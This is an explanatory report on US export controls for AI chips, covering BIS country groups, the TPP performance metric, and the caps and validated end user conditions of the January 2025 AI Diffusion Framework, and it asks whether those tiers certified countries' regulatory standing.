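# Conditioning AI chip exports on the importing country's regulatory standing

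## How US export controls sort countries

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on commercial goods that also have military uses. Since October 2022, its rules have covered AI chips, which are processors powerful enough to train or run advanced AI.

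The terms for foreign buyers of these chips depend partly on the buyer's country. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Japanese, Saudi and Chinese companies ordering the same server face three different procedures. A country's group can change, so the groups matter to anyone who hopes to reward good regulation with chip access.

### Why American rules reach chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. The United States claims authority over those chips through the foreign direct product rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls under US export rules if it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories everywhere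 use American design software and manufacturing tools, so in practice the rule covers nearly all AI chips.

A sale covered by the rules needs permission only in some cases, depending on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

### Licenses, exceptions and presumptions

An export that requires a license may go ahead only with US government permission or under a license exception. An exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets sellers who meet its conditions ship without applying. In October 2023, for example, BIS created an exception for certain less powerful data center chips and for fast chips not meant for data centers, such as gaming cards. To use it for sales to China, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, a seller must first notify the government, which decides within 25 days whether the sale qualifies or needs a license.

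When a seller needs a license, officials decide the application under a review policy set in the regulations. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason not to, and under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant can overcome the presumption, which few can expect to do for a commercial buyer. Case-by-case review falls between the two. The review policy can matter more than the license requirement itself, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change it without changing the list of countries. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved sales of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions, but left China in the same country groups.

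### How the rules measure a chip

The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule of October 2023, defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. One such operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The 2 is there because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication. Chips typically run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives a chip roughly the same score either way. Where the scores differ, the highest counts.

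The Nvidia H100 was the standard chip for training large models when BIS wrote the rule. Its fastest version performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 990 trillion multiply-accumulates. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the data, but the rule doesn't count that speedup.) The H100's TPP is therefore 2 × 990 × 8, or about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold for the strictest category of control.

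BIS added a second measure in 2023, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its density is 5.92 or more. Squire Patton Boggs explained that without this measure, a buyer could have avoided the TPP threshold by ordering a larger number of smaller chips. The H100, at 814 square millimeters, has a density of about 19.

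Regulators can also add up TPP across a whole facility. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips does this by requiring a license once a data center supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from certain countries, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

### The country groups

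The country groups predate AI chips by decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists them in a table, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, whose current form dates to 1996. The A groups contain partners, and the D groups contain countries of concern. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR*, their main use is to determine whether a seller may rely on a license exception. The chip rules also use them to determine whether a sale needs a license at all.

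| Group | What membership rests on | AI chips under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A:1 | Participation in the Wassenaar Arrangement, with three exceptions | No effect |
| A:5 | No published criteria | No license needed, even if the country is also in D:1, D:4 or D:5 |
| A:6 | No published criteria | Same as A:5 |
| D:1 | US national security concerns | License needed, presumption of approval |
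| D:4 | Concerns about missile technology | License needed, presumption of approval |
| D:5 | A US arms embargo | License needed, presumption of denial |

A country outside all of these groups needed no license either, and Macau was treated like a D:5 country. Many countries belong to several groups. China is in both D:1 and D:5, and the harsher treatment applies.

Country Group A:1 comes closest to an outside standard because it largely follows membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some 40 states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. BIS still uses some discretion, leaving out Malta, Russia and Ukraine, which all take part.

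A:5 members get the best terms, qualifying for the broadest form of an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers many military and dual-use goods. A:6 members get a narrower form. In the official table, neither column has a heading or stated criteria. Membership in A:5 nearly matches membership in the four international export control regimes: Wassenaar, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group (chemical and biological items) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The match is not exact, since Croatia and Mexico belong to the same three of the four, yet Croatia is in A:5 and Mexico, as Mondaq's *Recent Updates to US Export Control Regulations Further Ease UAV Restrictions* points out, is not.

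The United Arab Emirates belongs to none of the four multilateral export control regimes, but BIS moved it into A:5 in July 2026 (India had moved up years earlier). The reasons BIS gave in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) mostly concern the country's relationship with the United States: a defense partnership, support against Iran, trade, and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. BIS also credited the country with being a regional leader in controlling strategic trade, and noted that a BIS export control officer is stationed there. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Moving Up the Country Ladder* (2026) described the change as recognition of a trusted partner in the American technology supply chain.

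However, BIS kept the license requirement for AI chips going to the UAE, except for government agencies and companies that it approves by name. Japanese companies need neither a license nor individual approval, because Japan is in Country Group A:5.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases D:5 on the State Department's list of countries under US arms embargoes, and if the two lists differ, the State Department's prevails. After the State Department removed Cambodia from its list in November 2025, for example, BIS removed it from D:5 in what it called a conforming change. A country therefore leaves D:5 when US foreign policy toward it changes, and better customs inspections alone are not enough.

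### From one target to a map

The first AI chip controls, issued in October 2022, hardly used the country groups. BIS wanted to keep China from using advanced computing for weapons, military AI and surveillance, and the license requirement covered China and, soon afterwards, Macau. Chips sold to Vietnam or Saudi Arabia did not need a license under that requirement.

A chip sold freely to a third country could still be sent on to China. In October 2023, BIS extended the requirement to every country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6, citing the risk of diversion to China and Macau. Diversion means passing chips, or the use of them, to a buyer or country that the rules exclude. Squire Patton Boggs lists 45 affected destinations, including most of the Gulf and Central Asia. Israel is in D:4 but was not covered because it is also in A:6.

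The new requirement was mild for countries outside D:5, where its purpose was largely to let BIS see who was buying. BIS would presume approval, and it expected only about 200 more applications a year.

BIS's 2023 rule also required a license for sales anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Otherwise, a Chinese company could have built a data center in a country where the chips needed no license and trained its models there. The host country's standing makes no difference under this part of the rule, so a Chinese cloud company needs a license for its chips in Germany just as it does in Kazakhstan.

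A country's group was a poor indication of how well its customs service policed chips, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had borrowed the groups from lists that record concerns about missiles, embargoes and national security in general. Malaysia and Singapore were in none of the D groups, so chip exports to them didn't need a license in 2023. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS named both among five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The groups may have been a poor guide to that risk from the start, or smugglers may have moved to countries the rule had left open.

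The 2023 country list has nevertheless lasted. A January 2025 rule would have replaced it with a worldwide license requirement and three tiers of countries. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule, and it continued to enforce the license requirement only for the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that guidance from May 2026 confirmed that the headquarters test also still applied. The November 2026 rule then restored the older list in law, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and added the five new countries to it.

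### Three things a country can be judged on

People who talk about giving chips to "responsible" or "trusted" countries can mean quite different things.

Regulatory standing may mean export control enforcement, which is a country's ability to stop chips from being smuggled out. The evidence would be a law against re-exporting chips without permission, customs inspections, prosecutions, and cooperation with American investigators. BIS praised the UAE for its enforcement.

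They may mean data center security, which concerns whether thieves, spies or unapproved customers can get at the chips or the AI models stored on them. The natural way to check this is to inspect the data center and the company that runs it. BIS's conditions for selling H200-class chips to China work this way. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they cover the buyer's physical security and its screening of customers who might log in remotely. A national government is involved only if it sets the security standard or vouches for the companies that must meet it.

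Remote access makes these two harder to separate. A company in China can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, so nothing passes through customs. Wiley notes that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and narrowed that position only in November 2026.

Regulatory standing may also mean AI oversight, the country's rules and institutions for checking how advanced AI is developed and released on its territory. None of the country groups is based on this kind of oversight, such as whether a developer must test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or whether a regulator can demand the results or stop the release. The October 2022 and 2023 rules addressed dangerous uses of AI by keeping chips from certain users. How a friendly country supervised its own AI companies did not affect its access to chips, and BIS did not mention such supervision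 among its reasons for promoting the UAE.

A country can do well on one of these three and badly on another. It might have honest customs officers and well-guarded data centers but no law on AI development, or it might have a strict AI law and a free port with lax controls. Official language often doesn't distinguish between them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the January 2025 rule as giving access to companies and countries willing to accept "safety and security mitigations", a phrase that could cover all three.

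### What it takes to certify a country

Rating a country is easy, and governments do it all the time. Certifying its regulation is more demanding. A certification is a formal finding, against a published standard, that a country's regime is adequate, with consequences attached. It has five parts:

1. A published standard, so that a government can read in advance what it has to do.
2. An independent assessor, who checks the facts and has no commercial or diplomatic stake in the answer.
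3. A finding, in writing, on whether the country meets the standard and where it falls short.
4. A consequence, meaning that access to chips improves or worsens because of the finding.
5. A route to regain status, so that a country that fails knows what to fix and who will look again.

If the US wants to use chip access to change how other countries regulate, it probably matters most that countries have a standard to meet and a way to regain their standing if they lose it. Without a standard, a government cannot tell which reforms would improve its access. A country that sees no way to regain its standing has little reason to keep trying.

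The UAE's promotion to A:5 has some of these parts, including a consequence and a public statement of reasons that included a favorable judgment of the country's trade controls. But BIS, which made that judgment, used no published standard and is an agency of a government that wanted the partnership to grow. The rule sets out how individual companies can apply for approval, but it contains no test by which the UAE itself could lose its place in A:5 or regain it. Placement in D:5 has a clear source, an arms embargo, and a heavy consequence. But an embargo is a judgment about a government's conduct and its relations with Washington, which the country's export control office can do little to change.

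## The January 2025 tiers and what each allowed

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drew up a separate country list for the most powerful AI chips. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into three levels, soon called tiers, and used them to limit how many chips a company could buy in a year without a license, how many a country could accumulate by the end of 2027, and how much of its computing power a cloud company could keep abroad.

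BIS never enforced the rule. The new administration abandoned it two days before the compliance deadline of May 15, 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Commerce formally repealed it in the November 2026 rule on remote access, according to Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. The scheme is still worth examining because it tied specific quantities of chips to a country's status and to what its government was willing to promise.

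### A license for every country, with exceptions

By default, the rule required a license to export chips in the strictest control category, such as the Nvidia H100, to any country. Less powerful chips stayed under the 2023 country list. BIS then gave most buyers either an exemption from this requirement or a good chance of getting a license, depending on where they were based, where the chips were going and how many they wanted.

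The favored tier had 18 members besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS picked them because they had safeguards against diversion and AI industries that it expected to serve shared security interests. A new license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let companies based in these places buy any number of chips for use there.

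The eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* required the buyer to sign a one-time certification. The buyer promised that, unless BIS agreed, it would not pass the chips to companies located or based outside the favored tier, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The seller had to send BIS a copy only when the buyer's chips added up to 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

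A company could not use the exception if its headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the favored tier, even for a data center in a favored-tier country. A Polish company's data center in Germany, for example, did not qualify.

The embargoed tier consisted of Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which includes China. BIS kept the presumption of denial for them and for companies based there.

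Every other country was in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the favored list, which left Poland, Portugal and Greece, among others, in the middle tier. For some of these countries the change was large. Under the 2023 rule, a Polish company could buy any number of H100s without a US export license.

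### Converting the caps into chips

BIS wrote the caps in TPP, so they need converting before they mean much. The H100's TPP of about 15,800 is more exactly 15,824, and the cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet released with the rule, puts this cap at 50,000 "advanced GPUs" and does not name the chip. Its other numbers also point to the H100. It equates the small-order limit of 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 chips, or 15,824 TPP each. BIS seems to have chosen round numbers of H100s and multiplied them by the chip's TPP to set the limits.

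Because the cap was measured in total processing performance (TPP), it would have allowed fewer chips as chips got faster. A country that bought a model with twice the H100's TPP would have reached its limit at about 25,000 chips.

### Small orders

Take a Polish cloud company that wanted 20,000 H100s for a data center outside Warsaw. The order comes to about 316 million TPP.

The easiest route was the exception for small orders, which BIS called Low Processing Performance. Any company outside the embargoed tier could receive 26.9 million TPP of chips each calendar year without a license. That is about 1,700 H100s, so the Polish company would have needed almost 12 years to fill its data center this way.

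BIS blocked the obvious ways around the limit. It added up shipments from all sellers and counted them against the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so a buyer could not split a large order among its subsidiaries. Sellers had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. The buyer had to certify that the order would not take it over the limit, and the seller had to forward that certificate to BIS within 30 days. The seller also had to notify BIS before a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

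The exception for small orders was meant for buyers such as universities, hospitals and research organizations, and the White House said most orders qualified.

BIS set the limit well below the quantity needed to train the most advanced models. The rule set the threshold for such models at 10^26 training operations. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, 1,700 H100s would take nearly five years to perform that many operations.

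### The country allocation

For a bigger order, the Polish company could apply for an ordinary license. Officials would presume approval until the chips licensed to Poland since the start of 2025 reached 790 million TPP, and refuse applications after that. This cap, which BIS called the country allocation, covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole, so Poland would not have received another 50,000 chips each year.

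An order of 20,000 H100s would have used 40 percent of Poland's allocation. A second order of that size would have fit, but not a third. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not reserve any of the allocation for particular kinds of buyers, so in practice it would have gone to whoever applied first. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* included a dashboard where companies were to see how much of each country's allocation was left.

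A first-come, first-served system gives companies a reason to claim more than they need. BIS dealt with this by requiring a purchase order with each application and generally limiting the license to the quantity ordered. The license would normally last one year, compared with four years for most export licenses.

Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward the total, and neither did small orders under the exception. Chips that broke, got lost or left the country stopped counting. Chips that private companies shipped to factories and warehouses for manufacturing, testing or storage did not count either. A separate exception allowed these shipments as long as the finished products were not going to the embargoed tier.

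Foreign companies drew on the same allocation as local ones. If a German cloud company without any special status had obtained chips under license for a data center in Poland, BIS would have counted them against Poland's allocation.

Every country in the middle tier got the same allocation, so India could license no more chips than Iceland. BIS described this amount as enough to develop any model short of the frontier. By the arithmetic above, though, 50,000 H100s working together would pass 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS presumably did not expect a single buyer to get a country's whole allocation, and it expected the largest training runs to become much larger by 2027.

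### National validated end users

A validated end user is a company that BIS has cleared in advance to receive controlled goods without a license for each shipment. BIS opened the validated end user program to data centers in October 2024, and the January rule split the data center version in two.

National validated end user status allowed a company to build up a large stock of chips in one country. A company based anywhere outside the embargoed tier could apply, and it needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to operate. The limit rose over time:

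| Period | Limit per company in each country (TPP) | About how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
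| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Each limit is the total number of chips a company could have installed by that date, including those from earlier quarters. BIS estimated how large a cluster of chips the most advanced models would require over the next three years, then set each limit about 12 months, or one generation, behind that estimate to keep middle-tier data centers behind the leaders.

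The Polish company's 20,000 chips would have been within the limit, since the status allowed twice that many even in the first quarter.

Chips bought under national validated end user status did not count against the host country's allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a company that first buys chips under licenses, using up part of the allocation, and then gains the status. From then on, it has its own limit and no longer needs a license. Several companies could hold the status in the same country. Three in Poland could together have had 960,000 H100s by 2027, while all the buyers there that relied on ordinary licenses would have shared 50,000.

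The computing power a middle-tier country could have depended far more on how many companies in the country BIS was willing to approve than on the widely quoted cap of 50,000 chips.

Approval required what BIS called an intensive application process, with review by several agencies. The applicant had to list its current and potential customers and describe any business with the governments or militaries of embargoed countries. It also had to explain how it would prove that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested using ping times, which measure how long a signal takes to travel between the data center and a secure server nearby, because the signal would take too long if the chips had been moved to another continent.

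Officials could impose further requirements on a national applicant depending on the risks they saw in the location. BIS did not publish how it would rate those risks.

### Universal validated end users

BIS reserved universal validated end user status for companies based in the United States or another country in the favored tier, so the Polish company was ineligible. But an American or French cloud company with the status could have built the data center outside Warsaw and rented the chips to Polish customers.

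A single approval covered data centers everywhere except in the embargoed tier. BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days, and it bound itself not to add conditions beyond the published ones when granting the status. An approved company then had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data center and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

The limits on these companies were percentages of all the AI computing power that they, their parents and their subsidiaries owned:

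- No more than 25 percent could be outside the favored tier and the United States.
- No more than 7 percent could be in any one middle-tier country.
- Companies based in the United States had to keep at least half of it at home.

An American company with a million H100s could therefore have put up to 70,000 of them in Poland and up to 250,000 in all middle-tier countries combined, but would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. A French company of the same size would have faced the same limits of 7 percent in any one middle-tier country and 25 percent across all of them, but would not have had to keep half its chips in France. To put 20,000 chips near Warsaw, either company would have needed to own about 286,000.

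These chips, like those of national validated end users, did not count against Poland's allocation. The percentages favored the largest cloud companies, since a company with a million H100s could bring more chips into Poland than the country's entire allocation. The White House presented this as a way to let trusted companies expand quickly abroad while keeping the training of the most advanced models at home.

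If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed validated status.

### What validated companies had to accept

In a supplement to the rule, BIS set largely the same conditions for national and universal validated end users. The strictest requirements on physical, computer and personnel security were due to apply from January 2026.

- Each data center had to meet the "High" baseline of FedRAMP, the program under which the US government approves cloud services for its own agencies. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year.
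- Rooms with servers could have no windows. The site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.
- The company had to screen staff with access to the data center. It could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country.
- It had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment made by companies from embargoed countries.
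- It had to follow US restrictions on investing in sensitive Chinese technology as if it were American, even if it was not.
- It had to track chips in transit, report any theft or tampering within 30 days, and dispose of old chips in a way that BIS could verify.
- Twice a year, it had to report how many chips of each type it had at each site. National validated end users also had to list their customers. BIS could inspect records and facilities.
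- It needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan for doing so. It was responsible for making sure that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance, abusive collection of genetic data or other repression.

A company that broke these terms could lose its status in one country or worldwide, and BIS could refuse it further chips.

BIS also limited what validated companies could do with the chips. Without permission, they could not train a closed model using more than 10^26 operations in a middle-tier country, or rent out chips anywhere to a middle-tier company for that purpose. A closed model is one whose developer does not publish its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Validated companies could run such a model for users, and could fine-tune it using up to a quarter of the operations of the original training. A national validated end user with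 320,000 H100s in Poland could therefore have served one of the world's most advanced closed models to customers across Europe, but would have needed permission to train one there.

These conditions mostly concerned data center security, though some covered export controls and human rights. The requirement closest to an audit was an annual check by an outside assessor, who would have examined a company's security rather than a country's laws. Companies did not have to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and their host countries did not have to require such tests.

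### Model weights

The rule also required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and officials would by default deny licenses for recipients based outside the favored tier. Companies from the United States and the favored tier could still store such weights in middle-tier countries if the facility met the main security conditions. The rule exempted models with published weights, as well as closed models less capable than the best published ones.

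### What a government could gain by signing

If a middle-tier government gave Washington suitable assurances, BIS could also raise the country's allocation by up to 100 percent, to a maximum of 1.58 billion TPP, or about 100,000 H100s.

The State and Commerce Departments were to lead the talks. They could approach a government themselves, or a company could start the process by using its license application to request more than the allocation and name the foreign officials to contact. Once the US government decided the assurances were adequate, BIS would add the country to a second list, below the favored tier. That list was empty when BIS published the rule.

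The Bureau of Industry and Security described the assurances as a commitment to protect AI chips in a way consistent with US national security interests. It did not specify what laws a country needed, how officials would check them, or what would determine whether an increase was 50 or 100 percent. The White House said a government that signed would align its export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States, but the regulation's conditions do not include clean energy.

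Export controls and technology security correspond roughly to the first two things a country can be judged on, its enforcement against smuggling and the security of its data centers. Oversight of AI development was not on the list. The White House said the arrangements would cultivate "shared values regarding the development, deployment, and use of AI", but it set no requirements for governments based on those values.

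Eligibility for national validated end user status may have been a more valuable part of an agreement than the doubled allocation. Under paragraph 12 of the conditions for validated companies, a company could receive that status only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. A weaker provision of the same rule stated only that the two governments' assurances "may be sought" before BIS granted the status. BIS never had to settle which provision applied, or whether a single agreement would both double the allocation and meet the requirement for the status.

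If paragraph 12 applied, signing would have allowed Poland up to 50,000 more H100s through the allocation, and up to 320,000 for each Polish company that BIS then approved.

Under paragraph 12, either government could also withdraw from an arrangement. BIS could then revoke the status of national validated end users and, where it saw fit, stop universal validated end users from operating in the country. By then, a middle-tier country might have had several large data centers that relied on those approvals for new chips.

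## Whether the tiers certified national regimes, and why they were withdrawn

The January 2025 tiers gave 18 favored places almost unlimited access to AI chips without requiring their governments to promise anything new. If the tiers certified any country's regulation, they certified the regulation of these 18 places.

In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two criteria for choosing the countries. The first was that the government had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies. The second was that the country had "an ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI for the security and foreign policy interests the United States shares with its allies and partners.

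The first criterion concerns export control enforcement. The second concerns whether a country has an AI industry and whose interests that industry serves. Neither covers AI oversight or the security of data centers.

BIS restated the criteria six pages later, when it explained which companies could receive the weights of the most advanced closed models. The list of countries was the same, but the second criterion was now that companies would use AI in ways that might bring significant economic benefits, and BIS did not mention shared security interests. A government trying to qualify could not have told from this whether it needed a productive AI industry or a foreign policy aligned with that of the United States.

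BIS said it had spent a year studying the problem with the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. It may well have assessed each country privately, but it published no such assessments. It also issued the rule without first publishing a draft, as the law allows for export controls, so governments could comment only after BIS had assigned their countries to tiers.

### The five parts of a certification

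The rule offered three kinds of favorable status: a place on the favored list, a doubled allocation for governments that gave assurances, and validated status for companies. Their results on the five-part test were very different.

| Part | Favored list | Doubled allocation | National validated end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Two general criteria | A commitment to protect chips, contents unspecified | Detailed security and reporting conditions |
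| Independent assessor | None | None | Accredited outside assessor for the yearly security check, but US agencies grant the status |
| Written finding | A name on a list, without reasons | A name on a second list | A name and address in the regulations |
| Consequence | Unlimited chips for companies based there | Up to 100,000 H100s instead of 50,000 | Up to 320,000 H100s per company in each country by 2027 |
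| Route to the status | None described | Negotiation with the US government | Application to BIS |

The favored list affected countries' access to chips but lacked the other features of a certification scheme. BIS could have added a country at any time by amending the regulation, but its explanation of the rule described no procedure for a government that wanted to join. BIS planned to review the size of the allocations every year with other departments, but did not mention reviewing which countries were on the list.

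A middle-tier government that gave Washington every assurance it asked for would still have faced a cap. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a think-tank analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (Harithas, 2025), compared the rule to a train on which middle-tier countries could upgrade to business class but never to first class.

### One AI law, two kinds of member state

The European Union is a useful test because its members share so much law. BIS favored ten of the 27: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The European Parliament briefing *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) names the other 17: Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Austria, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Greece, Cyprus, Malta, Portugal, Luxembourg and the three Baltic states (Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania).

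The AI Act has been in force in all 27 EU member states since August 2024. Under the act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, which include the most advanced ones, so a Polish developer and a French one answer to the same regulator. Differences in AI oversight therefore can't explain why BIS favored France and not Poland. In January 2025, none of the act's obligations had begun to apply, so BIS had no record of member states' enforcement to compare.

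New Zealand and Taiwan were on the favored list, although neither had a law on AI development at the time. This is evidence against the possibility that BIS treated an AI law as a minimum requirement, which all 27 EU members met, and then chose among those members on other grounds.

The comparison is much less informative about export controls. A 2021 EU regulation on dual-use goods sets a common list of controlled items and common licensing rules, but each country's authorities decide license applications and inspect shipments, and each country sets its own penalties. BIS could have thought that German officials enforced the regulation well and Latvian officials did not. Harithas suspected something like this, a "secondary filter" that screened out friendly countries without the institutions or the rigor to enforce controls the way Washington does. Steptoe also described the tiers as based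 on the risk of diversion and misuse.

If enforcement was the reason, BIS did not apply that standard consistently. Fifteen of the 17, all but Cyprus and Malta, were in Country Group A:5, whose members get the best terms for many military and dual-use goods. Taiwan was only in A:6, yet it made the favored list. BIS may have held AI chips to a higher standard than other sensitive goods, but it did not say so. If Polish enforcement was the problem, Warsaw did not learn what to fix. Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs*, an opinion piece, says the Polish government tried to find out why it was left out and never got a clear answer from the Biden administration.

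US alliances explain the split even less well. Fourteen of the 17 belong to NATO, including Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly backed US security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine. Ireland, which BIS favored, is neutral.

A third possibility is diversion risk that has little to do with the quality of a country's officials. A country with a capable customs service can still lie on a busy smuggling route or host many Chinese-owned companies. BIS published nothing that would let an outsider distinguish this risk from weak enforcement.

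### Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and India

BIS did not say why it left these four countries off the favored list, though all had significant AI industries. Harithas guessed at the reasons for some of the omissions.

The guess was that Switzerland's neutrality explained its tier. A Swiss export control office can't change that neutrality, and BIS evidently did not object to Ireland's.

Israel's tier is harder to explain. Israel has one of the strongest technology industries outside the United States and close security ties to Washington, so it seems to meet the second criterion in either wording. The remaining explanations are doubts about diversion or a consideration that BIS did not list. Harithas gave no reason specific to Israel.

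Singapore is the clearest case of a country whose AI oversight did not earn it a better tier. In November 2024, two months before the rule, the US Commerce Department helped launch an international network of government AI safety institutes. Singapore and Kenya were among its founding members, and BIS, which is part of the same department, put both in the middle tier. Harithas thought BIS saw Southeast Asian countries as diversion risks. That is plausible for Singapore, since BIS named it as a diversion risk in 2026.

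India was in Country Group A:5 but received the same allocation as every other middle-tier country, including, as Harithas pointed out, Yemen. Harithas attributed India's treatment to its history of nonalignment. BIS called the shared allocation a uniform default, and middle-tier governments started from it whether their export controls were excellent or almost nonexistent.

### Did the rule reward commitments?

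A defender of the rule could say this puts too much weight on the country lists. BIS wrote that sending advanced AI abroad carried some risk of theft or diversion even when the recipient was a validated company in an allied country "with a robust export control system". If good national controls can't guarantee that a particular data center is safe, it makes sense to examine the data center itself.

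The rule did this for large buyers. It offered them far more chips if they agreed to "concrete, verifiable, and robust security measures", and BIS said that one purpose of the country caps was to encourage companies to qualify. On this view, the uniform allocation was also sensible, because BIS didn't have to grade more than a hundred governments and any of them could improve on the default by making a deal.

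This is a good defense of the company program, which came close to certifying data center security. The conditions were public, an outsider checked some of them every year, and a company that broke them could lose its status.

It works less well for governments, because BIS left the contents of their assurances open. Government assurances were never tested either. In July 2025, the list of countries that had given them was still blank in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations (*Supplement No. 5 to Part 740*, 2025). By then, BIS had stopped enforcing the rule, so governments had little reason to sign.

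Newcomers would also have found the company conditions harder to meet. Harithas noted that large cloud companies from the United States and other favored countries already had the security systems and compliance staff. Many companies in the middle tier would have had to replace the Chinese networking equipment they used because it was cheap. Data centers usually carry heavy debt, so an owner waiting for approval might have had to make loan payments on empty server racks. Harithas expected many owners to rent the space to an American cloud company that already had approval. In that case, most of the reward for secure data centers would have gone to companies that did not need an incentive.

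### Was it a list of allies?

The officials who announced the rule linked favorable treatment to alliance with the United States. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and "closely allied countries". The announcement said the exception for 18 countries was for "certain allies and partners".

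Harithas sorted the list into members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, close Western or NATO allies, and countries important to the semiconductor industry, with some overlap. Every country on the list fits at least one of these groups. If BIS had been rewarding only good controls against diversion, one might expect the list to include at least one country with excellent enforcement and no special relationship with Washington. Ireland comes closest, but it hosts many of the European data centers of American cloud companies.

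However, being an ally was not enough, since BIS favored only 12 of the 31 NATO members besides the United States. Officials most likely started with close partners and then dropped those they trusted less to prevent diversion, or whose AI industries mattered less to them. This would fit both published criteria. It would also mean that regulation played some part in the choice, though outsiders cannot tell how much.

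Whichever explanation is right, a government that wanted to move up could not have learned from it which law to pass. Harithas thought this would do lasting damage. Countries accept an unequal system more easily if they believe they could rise in it, even if few ever will, but under the rule most of the world could expect to stay a generation behind.

### Objections and replies

The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that letting the EU buy chips without limits was in America's security and economic interest. It called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". Virkkunen and Šefčovič also said they looked forward to discussing the matter with the next administration, which would take office a week later.

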